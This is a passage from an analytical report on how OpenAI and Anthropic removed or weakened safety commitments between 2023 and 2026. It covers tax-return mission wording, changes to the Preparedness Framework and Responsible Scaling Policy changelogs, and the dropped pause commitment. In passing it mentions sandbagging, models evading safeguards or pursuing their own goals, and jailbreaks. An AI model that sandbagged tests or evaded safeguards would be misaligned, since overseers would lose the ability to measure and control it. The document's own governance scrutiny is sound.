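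The pledge may also be expiring on its own terms, since the companies meant it to last only until regulations covered the same issues. In the version updated on 23 July 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a separate framework for complying with SB 53, a California law on AI safety, and other regulations. The company could argue that such rules have started to replace parts of what it promised in 2023. That argument would be hard to extend to research on bias, which is not the subject of SB 53.

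Other documents also depended on the page. In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which the OECD published that April, the company had to explain how it defines and classifies risks, and it referred readers to the "Risk Identification" section of its hub. If Anthropic edits that section, it changes its answer to an international reporting scheme without filing anything new.

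### Other text that left the same page

Anthropic rewrote the "Risk Identification" section sometime between February and August 2025. In the earlier version, it wrote that models with certain dangerous capabilities "would present intolerable levels of risk" if stored under its existing safeguards. By August the sentence was gone. The deletion is less alarming than it looks, because the sentence described the safeguards of the time and would have gone out of date once Anthropic improved them. The new text still tied each capability threshold to required protections.

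A deletion in the privacy section did weaken a promise. In the earlier copy, Anthropic said that by default it did not train its models on prompts or outputs from free or paid users. In the July 2026 version, it wrote instead that customers can opt out of training. The company had announced this change to its users in August 2025, but someone who knew only the commitments page would have found the promise missing, with no explanation.

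The summary of the usage policy is harder to judge. In the earlier copy, the policy "strictly prohibits" uses including "activities related to political campaigns or elections". By August 2025, this had become "disruptive and deceptive activities related to elections". Read literally, the new wording would permit an honest campaign leaflet, which the old wording prohibited. But the page only summarises the policy, so a reader would have to compare two versions of the policy itself to find out whether the rule had changed or only the summary.

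Anthropic has since made this kind of comparison easier. Its July 2026 page offers archived copies for each half-year from January 2025, which is more than most companies provide for a web page. But one copy every six months can miss a passage that the company deletes and then restores in between, as may have happened with the White House pledge.

### "Safely" in OpenAI's tax return

OpenAI's deletion is easier to document because both wordings are on dated tax forms. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 has the phrase "safely benefits humanity". In the return for 2024, which Altman signed on 17 November 2025, OpenAI cut the mission statement to one sentence about AI that "benefits all of humanity".

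Gioino (2026) incorrectly wrote in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the word "safely" was in every previous filing. The mission statement in OpenAI's 2020 *Form 990*, for instance, does not include it. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) compared the wording for every year since 2016 and found that OpenAI added "safely" only in the 2022 filing.

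| Filing for | What the mission statement said about safety | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | OpenAI wants to "help the world build safe AI technology" | First version |
| 2018 and 2019 | Same | Drops the wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way" |
| 2020 | Same | Drops "as a whole" after "humanity" |
| 2021 | OpenAI's own goal is to "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | "General-purpose artificial intelligence" replaces "digital intelligence" |
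| 2022 and 2023 | Adds that its AI "safely benefits humanity" | None of substance |
| 2024 | Nothing | Drops "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |

The word "safely" lasted for only two filings, but the 2024 statement is the first that doesn't mention safety.

The 2018 deletion arguably matters more than the loss of "safely". OpenAI had told the tax authority that it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly, a fairly specific statement about how it would behave. It removed the sentence without replacing it.

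Willison published his comparison on 13 February 2026, 88 days after Altman signed the form. Gioino's article followed ten days later. Someone may have noticed the change sooner, because Ebrahim wrote that it had gone largely unreported "outside highly specialized outlets", which implies that somebody had already covered it. Still, the lag was probably much longer than the two days that OpenAI's military edit took to surface, because reporters check usage policies more often than tax returns.

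### The case that OpenAI only shortened the sentence

The new wording may well have meant very little. The instruction on the tax form is to "briefly describe" the organisation's mission, and OpenAI had used the short version elsewhere for years. Its 2018 charter has almost the same words, and OpenAI (2024) used them again in a post about its corporate structure on 27 December, almost eleven months before Altman signed the return.

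The old phrase also remains further down in the same return, where OpenAI described its work for the year. It referred there to the importance of "building general-purpose artificial intelligence that safely benefits humanity" and to the safety committee it formed in May 2024. If OpenAI had been trying to erase the idea, it would presumably have removed that phrase too.

OpenAI has given a similar explanation. Gioino quotes the company as saying that it "rephrased our mission" and planned to achieve it "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". On this account, safety is the means of benefiting humanity, so a mission statement that gives only the goal can leave safety out.

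Willison points out that the tax authority can use the mission statement on a nonprofit's tax return to judge whether the nonprofit is sticking to its purpose and deserves its exemption. In its 2024 return, OpenAI stated that its related organisations are "legally bound" to pursue the mission, which would make the mission's exact wording important.

The wording of OpenAI's mission became more important after October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed to let OpenAI convert into a more conventional business. According to Ebrahim, the new company's board must consider only the mission, and not financial issues, when it deals with safety and security. But the mission no longer mentions safety. Ebrahim concludes that it will be hard to hold the directors accountable, particularly since all but one of them sit on both the nonprofit's board and the company's.

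His argument about the mission statement is fair, but the agreement has other protections. It lets a safety committee on the nonprofit's board stop the release of a product because of its risks, however the mission is worded.

OpenAI may have dropped "safely" for brevity, but the removal of the clause about money is harder to explain that way. OpenAI had kept "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" in every filing since 2016, long after its charter adopted the shorter mission. It removed the clause the month after it agreed to a structure designed to attract more private investment. The clause had become awkward to keep, so its removal is better evidence of how OpenAI had changed than the removal of "safely".

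### Why a deletion is so hard to read

When a company deletes a rule without explanation, critics have no new wording to examine and no stated reason to test. They have more to work with when one rule replaces another. In 2024, OpenAI's usage policy replaced a ban on military use with a rule about weapons, and people could argue about the new wording and work out roughly what it allowed.

When a passage disappears from a company's website, outsiders can't tell from the gap alone whether the cause was a redesign, a change of policy or neglect. All three explanations fit what happened to Anthropic's White House pledge. The company had renamed the page, which suggests a redesign. It had left an old date on a page it was still editing, which suggests careless upkeep. And a new president had just repealed his predecessor's AI order, which gave the company a political reason to distance itself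 from the pledge.

Anthropic's decision to restore the text does not show that the deletion was an honest mistake, because a company caught deleting it deliberately would also have restored it. Better evidence for an innocent explanation is that Anthropic was still describing its research on discrimination in July 2026. If it had wanted to please the Trump administration, those descriptions would have been an obvious thing to cut.

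A website redesign cannot explain OpenAI's case, since somebody had to write the new sentence on the form. But Altman's signature doesn't show that he or anyone else deliberately dropped "safely". Whoever prepared the return may have copied the mission from the website. The form alone doesn't support the more worrying interpretation, so Ebrahim also cites a report by Platformer, a technology news outlet, that OpenAI had disbanded its "mission alignment" team. That report is relevant, but a company can also close a team because it has moved the work elsewhere.

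Deleting a commitment through neglect is still somewhat worrying, because voluntary commitments depend on people inside the company remembering them. A company that loses track of a promise on its own website may also lose track of it when deciding whether to release a model.

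## What a changelog records and what it leaves out

OpenAI and Anthropic both revised their safety frameworks in the spring of 2025 and published lists of what they had changed. Outsiders didn't have to discover these revisions on their own, as they did with the deletions from Anthropic's website and OpenAI's tax return. But the companies wrote the lists themselves, and some changes are visible only to someone who compares the old and new documents.

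### OpenAI drops persuasion and adds a clause about rivals

OpenAI released version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the revision as a set of "targeted improvements". The framework's changelog has twelve items.

The change that drew the most criticism was the removal of persuasion from the risks OpenAI tracks in its 2025 version. In 2023 OpenAI had promised to test its models for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, autonomy and persuasion. It would rate a model High for persuasion if the model's output could match the influence of "a country-wide change agent", because such a model might "dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes". Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could not release a model that still scored High with safeguards in place.

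OpenAI named this change in the announcement, which puts it at step 1 of the disclosure scale. It explained that under the new version it tracks a capability only if the possible harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and it judged that persuasion does not meet these criteria. It added that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, and that it would deal with the rest by restricting political campaigning with its tools and investigating misuse.

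In 2023 OpenAI counted tests for deception and social engineering under its old persuasion category. It now lists both among its "research categories", areas it studies but does not promise to measure before each release.

Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported the next day, in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, that experts disagreed about the decision. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, called it a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, thought OpenAI had ignored the danger to children and to people in authoritarian states. But an anonymous safety researcher outside OpenAI thought the change was reasonable because persuasion is hard to measure before release and is a vaguer risk than a biological attack.

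Persuasion is hard to measure, but OpenAI wrote the five criteria and used them to exclude persuasion in the same revision, and it did not argue that its models had become less persuasive. Usage rules also work differently from tests, because people who run influence operations are unlikely to obey a ban on campaigning, so OpenAI has to catch them after it has released the model.

The other change that drew criticism was the clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. The argument for it is that OpenAI's restrictions prevent less harm if attackers can already get the same help from an unprotected model. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the clause as a sign that nothing the company says about safety is "carved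 in stone".

Goldman and Kahn read the clause as allowing OpenAI to release a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Their reading goes a little further than the text, which requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival and to share information that proves it. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a comparable clause in a footnote. Instead of promising to stay more protective than the rival, Anthropic said it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

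OpenAI's changelog entry for the rival clause begins with "Clarify", although the 2023 text contains nothing on the subject. But the entry does mention what happens if another company releases a dangerous system, so a careful reader would have learned of the clause from the changelog alone.

### One entry, compared with the diff

The change to tests of fine-tuned models is different. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, can bring out abilities that are hard to reach with prompts. For instance, someone who wanted help with a biological weapon might train a model on virology papers and get better answers than the original model would give.

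In 2023, OpenAI promised to test both ordinary versions of a model and versions without safeguards that it had fine-tuned for the kind of misuse in question.

Item 6 of the 2025 changelog covers the same subject. OpenAI wrote that it would "Provide more detail on our capability elicitation approach". *Elicitation* means getting a model to show the most it can do. According to the entry, OpenAI would "consider a range of techniques" to approximate the most that attackers could be expected to get out of a model. The rest of the entry distinguishes automated tests from deeper ones that may involve human experts, and doesn't mention fine-tuning.

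OpenAI rewrote the framework so thoroughly that a mechanical diff would mark almost every line. The relevant wording is short enough to compare by hand:

| | Wording on how OpenAI tests a model |
|---|---|
| Removed | Tests on "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector" |
| Removed | An aim of testing the "worst known case" |
| Added | A version with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals" |
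| Added | Tests "tailored depending on the level of expected access" |
| Added | As an example of such tailoring, "doing finetuning if the weights will be released" |

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can fine-tune the model freely. OpenAI sells access to most of its models without releasing the weights. So a promise that had covered every tested model became an example that applies to the few whose weights OpenAI releases.

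A reader of the entry alone would miss this. "Provide more detail" suggests that the old duty is still there and OpenAI has explained it better. The entry discloses that the new aim is to match what attackers could be expected to achieve, but not that the old aim was the worst known case. The announcement leaves out fine-tuning too.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed the change within a day. "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote on X, objecting that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. He was almost right, but the framework still requires those tests for models with released weights. In the same response, he said he was "overall happy" to see the framework updated, and that the update was probably a lot of work and not strictly required.

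There is a reasonable case for the new rule. An attacker who can only send prompts to a model on OpenAI's servers cannot fine-tune it, so a test on a fine-tuned version may exaggerate the danger. If OpenAI later lets customers fine-tune the model, that change can require a new assessment under the framework. Testing a version that hardly ever refuses is also already demanding, because refusals hide little of the model's knowledge.

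The narrower rule is weak against theft, because anyone who steals the weights can fine-tune the model whether or not OpenAI meant to release it. Anthropic's policy at the time required testers to assume that theft was possible and to consider what an attacker might gain by fine-tuning. OpenAI could have defended its rule, but only after telling readers that it was narrower. The change belongs at step 2 because OpenAI announced the update without mentioning this part of it.

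### Other duties that OpenAI dropped

Fine-tuning was not the only omission. The table compares some of OpenAI's other promises from 2023 with the 2025 text and with the changelog.

| Promise in 2023 | Provision in 2025 | Changelog |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency safety drills, with at least one a year recommended | Continuous testing of safeguards | "Deprioritize safety drills", with a reason |
| New tests whenever "effective compute" more than doubles | Tests before each covered release, and during development if forecasts justify them | Not mentioned |
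| Independent audits of test results | Outside testing in some cases, "when available and feasible" | Not mentioned |
| A monthly risk report to the company's leaders and board | Reports on each covered release; a board committee can require more | Not mentioned |

*Effective compute* measures how much a model has grown, counting both the computing power used in training and improvements in method. The old trigger therefore required OpenAI to test a much larger model even if it had no plans to release it. The new rule still requires testing before release, but makes testing during development depend on OpenAI's own forecasts.

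OpenAI had said that independent experts "will" audit the results, though its internal safety group could set how often. Under the 2025 version, outside testing happens only if OpenAI decides that a release needs deeper testing and outside testers are available.

The entry on safety drills shows that OpenAI could write a frank changelog when it wanted to. OpenAI used a verb that plainly means doing less and explained that it preferred to attack its own safeguards continuously, which gave readers a reason they could dispute. It dropped the monthly report under an entry that begins "Clarify the governance process", without giving readers a reason to dispute.

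Another entry is misleading, though accurate in one sense. OpenAI wrote that it removed the risk levels "low" and "medium" because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. But "medium" had been part of its central rule in 2023, which allowed the release only of models that scored "medium" or below with their safeguards on. OpenAI presumably meant, correctly, that nothing happened until a model reached High.

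The larger change was in how OpenAI checks safeguards. It used to rerun its capability tests on the protected model and look at the score, but now it relies on the Safety Advisory Group's judgement. OpenAI recorded this in the changelog and called the old method "flawed". That criticism was fair, because a model can score low by refusing every test question even if a clever user could get around its refusals. But outsiders can check a score more easily than a committee's judgement.

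The revision also brought improvements. Commentators praised the clearer risk categories and the attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards. OpenAI introduced the Safeguards Report and added a category for *sandbagging*, when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology found it useful for companies to explain their risk management openly, but worried that they might lower a risk's priority just as their models were getting close to it.

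### Anthropic's footnote on insiders

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a name modelled on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. In 2025 ASL-2 was the company's baseline. ASL-3 has stricter rules against misuse and stronger protection against theft of model weights.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic published version 2.2 of the policy, in which it changed what ASL-3 requires against theft by its own employees. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic made the change in a footnote:

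| | Versions 2.0 and 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the controls must address | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| What falls outside the standard | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Who counts as sophisticated | No definition | Anyone with permanent access to systems that "process model weights", or able to request temporary access |
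| When Anthropic will improve the protections | During "ASL-4 preparations" | During "ongoing preparations for higher security levels" |

Anthropic wrote in the changelog that the standard now excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised ones, whereas it had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" explicitly. On its version-history page, Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" to a footnote and linked to a *redline*, a copy of the policy with the edits marked. The main text of its ASL-3 announcement did not mention the amendment, so the case belongs at step 3. It is about as open as a step 3 case gets, since Anthropic quoted the old exclusion and gave reasons for the new one in the changelog entry.

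Even so, the entry leaves out the footnote's definition of "sophisticated insider." An ordinary engineer counts as sophisticated, regardless of skill, if the job comes with access to the right systems. Most people would take the term to mean a skilled thief, perhaps a trained spy. The entry also omits that Anthropic had gone from promising to address "most" insider risk to promising to address "basic" insider risk.

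The definitions also overlap. A basic insider does not have access, while a sophisticated insider has permanent access or can request temporary access. An employee who could request access but hasn't done so fits both definitions, so it is unclear from the policy whether ASL-3 has to protect against that person.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, criticised the change the day after the launch. He pointed out that Anthropic had not explained which systems "process model weights" or how many of its staff could access those systems. If the phrase covers all work with the weights except through a tightly restricted interface, the exclusion could apply to much of the technical staff. He also doubted that Anthropic could stop organised criminals, whom the standard still covers, without also being able to stop insiders. Criminals commonly break into an employee's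 account and use its access.

Anthropic had given its reasons in the changelog. ASL-3 applies to two kinds of danger. The first is a model that helps people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic argued that this danger comes from many people getting hold of an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that defeats the model's refusals) than through theft. It thought the few employees able to steal the weights made little difference. The second is a model that can do the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. Here Anthropic mainly worried that the model would sabotage the company from inside, which does not require theft.

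The argument about weapons is fairly strong, though Greenblatt replied that a stolen model could still spread widely if thieves wanted it for some other reason. The argument about research is weaker. Anthropic's policy required the ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to prevent theft, for a model that could replace a junior researcher. If theft hardly matters at this level, that counts against the whole requirement, not just the part about insiders. Greenblatt thought theft mattered a good deal here, because a less careful developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own research.

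The timing worried Greenblatt more, because Anthropic might have found that its security did not meet the old standard and then lowered the standard before the launch. He did not claim to know that this had happened, and he offered innocent explanations too. For example, Anthropic could have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep.

Some of the security measures that Anthropic announced on launch day should also help against insiders. Two people must authorise access to the weights, and the company limits how quickly data can leave the systems that hold them, which makes the large weight files harder to smuggle out. Anthropic also said that it would continue to improve its protection against "more sophisticated insider threats". Its actual security may therefore have been better than the new footnote required, but outsiders could not tell whether it was,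 and after the change Anthropic was no longer committed to providing that protection.

Greenblatt also credited Anthropic for keeping a page of changes and explaining them, and he thought other companies had made worse security commitments. He relied on a redline, which was then available only for the latest revision. By July 2026 Anthropic had redlines for five revisions, but not for versions 2.0 and 2.1, where an older promise had disappeared.

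### The promise to define ASL-4

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) defined the safety levels ASL-2 and ASL-3 and promised to define later ones before they were needed: "We commit to define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models". This was meant to ensure that the company always had rules for its next model before building it. In a table, Anthropic added that it would define both the dangerous capabilities and the tests for early signs of them.

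The promise changed in two steps. On 15 October 2024, Anthropic published version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which it described in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) as "more flexible and nuanced". In version 2.0, Anthropic wrote that it "will update this policy" with the capability thresholds for ASL-4, and that it would check any model that needed ASL-3 against those thresholds before deploying it. The deadline therefore moved from before training to before deployment, and Anthropic now promised thresholds without promising to define the tests in advance.

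The October changelog has no entry for this. It does record a related change, in which Anthropic replaced "prespecified evaluations" with a case, made each time, that a model was far enough from a threshold. An expert might have worked out from that entry what had happened to the promise about ASL-4 tests. In an online discussion, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one critic complained that dropping predefined tests made the company's red lines vaguer. Another replied that the old policy had not specified any tests in full detail either.

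Anthropic did not say outright until the changelog for version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, that it had "decided not to maintain a commitment to define ASL-N+1 evaluations," where N is whatever level its models had reached. It explained that dangerous capabilities do not fall neatly into levels, so the old rule added needless complexity. The company promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

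Anthropic also summarized version 2.1 on its website. The summary includes the new promise to reconsider the thresholds but leaves out the old promise it replaced, so someone who read only that page would not have known that a commitment had been removed.

The dispute began on 22 May, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the company had released an ASL-3 model without keeping its promise to define ASL-4. A spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. After the article was published, Anthropic added that its current policy did define thresholds for ASL-4. An Anthropic employee also said this online, adding that the company had tested the model against those thresholds before release.

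The policy partly supports this. Version 2.2 has one threshold for a model that substantially helps a state's weapons programme and another for a model that dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic expected both to require security at ASL-4 or above, but it had not yet specified the ASL-4 safeguards and said it planned to add more in a future update. Obsolete noted that the policy also lacked the tests for early warning signs that Anthropic had promised in 2023.

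Anthropic broke its promise, though it kept some of the substance. It did not drop the promise openly in the October revision, but did so five and a half months later in the March revision, at the end of a long document. Obsolete initially missed the disclosure, then updated its article to say that Anthropic had discussed the change in the redline. A reader commented that Anthropic had put the change in its changelog, "albeit not so explicitly on their website".

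The spokesperson objected to the suggestion that Anthropic could change the policy whenever it liked, because the board has to approve each change and consult the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is a meaningful check on the people who run the company, but it does not help the public, who see only the revised policy and whatever Anthropic chooses to write about it.

### What a good changelog would contain

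Most of the missing information in these cases would have fit in a sentence or two. For every change to a duty, a company could quote the old wording next to the new, including definitions and footnotes. OpenAI's entry on testing might have read: "We used to promise tests on versions fine-tuned for misuse. We now expect to do this only when we release a model's weights." Anthropic could have written that its security standard no longer covered employees with access to the systems that process model weights.

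In October 2024, Anthropic recorded in its changelog that it would run full assessments every six months instead of every three, explaining that the shorter interval had left teams too little time to improve their methods. It also admitted on its website that its latest tests had been three days late under the old rule. A reader of that entry knows what the company used to promise, what it promises now, why it changed and whether it had been keeping the rule. In July 2026, Anthropic was similarly exact about who inside the company gets its full risk reports. It now requires sharing them with at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance.

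A changelog needs a separate list of removed promises. A company that writes one by going through the new document tends to describe what is there, so even an honest author can easily overlook a duty that was dropped without a replacement. A redline doesn't help after a complete rewrite like OpenAI's. The company would have to go through the old document duty by duty and say where each one went. OpenAI's 2023 framework is short enough that the list would probably fit on two or three pages.

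The choice of verb matters too. OpenAI used "clarify" to describe a new permission to lower its safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic put the removal of two security commitments under a heading that began "Clarified", though it did state the removal in the text below. If companies labeled each change as demanding more of them, less, or the same, readers could find the important entries quickly. Companies would sometimes mislabel a change, by mistake or to flatter themselves, but others could check the labels.

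An entry should also say whether the change affects a model the company is about to release. Anthropic could have added that it expected to apply the narrower insider rule within days without weakening its reasons for the change. It could also have said whether its security met the old standard, which Greenblatt could not determine from outside.

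## Weakening a commitment in the open: Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic used a footnote to narrow its security standard in May 2025. On 24 February 2026 it gave up the pause commitment at the centre of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a much bigger change. This time the company published a long post explaining its reasons, and senior staff publicly defended the decision the same day.

### The old promise and what replaced it

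In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, Anthropic publicly promised not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels". If a model reached a new level of danger before the safeguards for that level were ready, Anthropic was supposed to stop until they were.

The promise to pause always had an exception, and Williams and Freund describe how it grew in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the AI governance research group GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a "clearly bad actor" was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From the policy's second version on, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if any other developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds,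 or was about to, without equivalent protection. So Anthropic had promised to pause unless a less careful competitor was close behind, although many people took the promise to be binding.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has a table that lists, for each dangerous capability, what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could help a team of experts make a new kind of biological weapon, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 ones to a wider range of uses. Its much more demanding recommendation for the industry is that a developer make a "strong argument" that its model does not make an attack with such a weapon significantly more likely. This would probably require security good enough to stop state-level thieves. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit" to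 following these recommendations unilaterally.

To make up for this, the company added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it grades itself on. It calls them "not hard commitments", though it says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it can't meet it. One early goal was to build a way of attacking its own safeguards that worked at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

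Anthropic also promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the models it has released and some it uses only internally. In each report, it must explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks. If it decides to go ahead partly because rivals would impose similar risks anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it did to press for regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve these reports. When a report relies heavily on the argument about rivals, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too.

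Outside experts must review a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that a reader could not judge the report's conclusions. Anthropic's own officers, board or trust decide whether it has removed that much. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they can publish anything except confidential information.

### When Anthropic would still delay a model

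An appendix to version 3.0 sets out commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them include a promise to delay.

| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
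| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement on Anthropic's own and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

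In version 3.0, "highly capable" meant in practice that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic does not promise in the appendix to delay anything below that level, even a model that could help an amateur build a known biological weapon. It does promise to keep its ASL-3 protections for such a model, but Williams and Freund point out that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not maintain them.

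Above that level, Anthropic's promises to delay cover the situations where a delay would harm it least. If it is far ahead, it has time to wait, and if all its rivals are careful, waiting does not let a reckless one take the lead. It does not promise to delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is roughly the situation it gave as its reason for the rewrite. Anthropic wrote that this situation "looks likely enough that we want to prepare for it".

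Uncertainty also makes a delay less likely. Both promises require good evidence about what competitors have and how safe it is, and Anthropic warns that it often won't have enough.

### The argument for dropping the commitment

Anthropic's main argument is that no company can keep AI safe alone. It says that if one developer stops and the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, likewise argued to the press that a unilateral pause would not help.

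In its post about the new version, Anthropic added that it might be unable to meet the higher requirements. It cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have avoided this problem by defining its future safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought that would betray the spirit of the policy.

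Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, was more concerned with how the old rules affected people inside the company. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have had to stop work, perhaps for years. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models fell short of the thresholds or that the safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made an unreasonable judgment, but he wanted a policy that made it easier to be honest.

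Anthropic's own statements suggest he had a point. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote on its policy page that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published a report on that risk anyway, then removed both the threshold and the requirement in version 3.0.

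Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would alert others to the danger. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that its models gave little help to would-be makers of biological weapons. Nine months later, after supporting a laboratory trial, it still could not show that the risk was high. Anthropic calls this situation the "zone of ambiguity". A company that paused in this zone would have little evidence to show governments, and Karnofsky expected it to look alarmist while its rivals raised money and recruited more easily.

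### The argument against

Hermle and Leicht, two early critics of safety frameworks, predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. The rewrite partly supports their prediction, since Anthropic dropped the commitment as its models were approaching the levels at which it would have been burdensome. But Anthropic kept some inconvenient commitments. It built the ASL-3 protections, although it narrowed one of their requirements shortly before it had to meet them, and Williams and Freund stress that version 3.0 did not lower any existing safeguard. The prediction fits best for promises that Anthropic had not yet had to carry out.

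Williams and Freund note that the rewrite changed Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones, whereas it now starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. They partly accept the objection that little changed because the old policy already let Anthropic continue if a careless rival was close, and they had never thought an actual pause was likely. In a close race the two policies might produce the same behaviour, but under the old one Anthropic would have had to invoke an exception and defend it. Now it can explain itself in a Risk Report, which Williams and Freund expect to provoke a much smaller reaction than a broken pause commitment.

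The claim that acting alone does not help is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's beliefs about its own influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which rivals copy responsible practices to avoid losing recruits and customers. He calls these effects "very strong". He reports that Anthropic unilaterally committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and that a White House accord then advocated similar steps across the industry. If Anthropic's example is that powerful, a pause or a retreat might also have influenced other companies.

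Many companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worried that its retreat might lead some of them to weaken their own without adding anything like the Risk Reports. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers later found similar retreats at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic cannot have caused all of these, since OpenAI added its clause about rivals in 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite.

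Williams and Freund also thought Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals or board approval before it releases its most capable models. They argued that if governments alone can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

They still ended up more positive than they began. They compared three options: keeping the promise and actually pausing, keeping it and using the exit when the time came, or dropping it openly and adding new measures. They preferred dropping it openly, because pausing would make Anthropic lose its place at the front and using the exit would tempt the company to play down the extra risk from its own models.

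Anthropic could also have kept the old promise, including its exit, and added the Risk Reports. Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic had to use the exit, and did not think it would obviously have been wrong. His main objection was that staff would have had two incompatible plans, one aimed at achievable goals and the other at whatever would make the risk very low. This is a reasonable objection to combining the old policy with the Roadmap, but a weaker one to adding the Risk Reports. He accepted that the reports conflicted less with the old policy, though he feared that staff would have felt the same pressure when writing them.

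### How openly Anthropic described the loss

Readers could not tell from the first two paragraphs of Anthropic's post that the company was promising less. In the first, Anthropic announced the third version of its "voluntary framework". In the second, it said it was updating the policy to reinforce what had worked, improve it "where necessary" and add measures for transparency and accountability.

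The word "pause" does not appear in the post. Further down, Anthropic admits that the old requirements might be impossible to meet alone and that it is adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments". A careful reader could infer that Anthropic was lowering its standards, but would have to know the old policy to realise that it was giving up a promise to stop.

Anthropic was franker in the policy itself, writing that the previous version had committed it to acceptable levels of risk "without regard to" what other developers did, and that this had changed. Karnofsky was even franker in a passage that Williams and Freund quote, calling the move away from implied commitments to pause "the biggest change of RSP v3".

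Press coverage split in a similar way. A trade news site's headline, *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy With Risk Reports, External Review*, lists only additions, but Engadget presented the rewrite as weakening the company's safety pledge. Because Kaplan spoke to the press about pausing, reporters did not have to compare documents to discover the loss.

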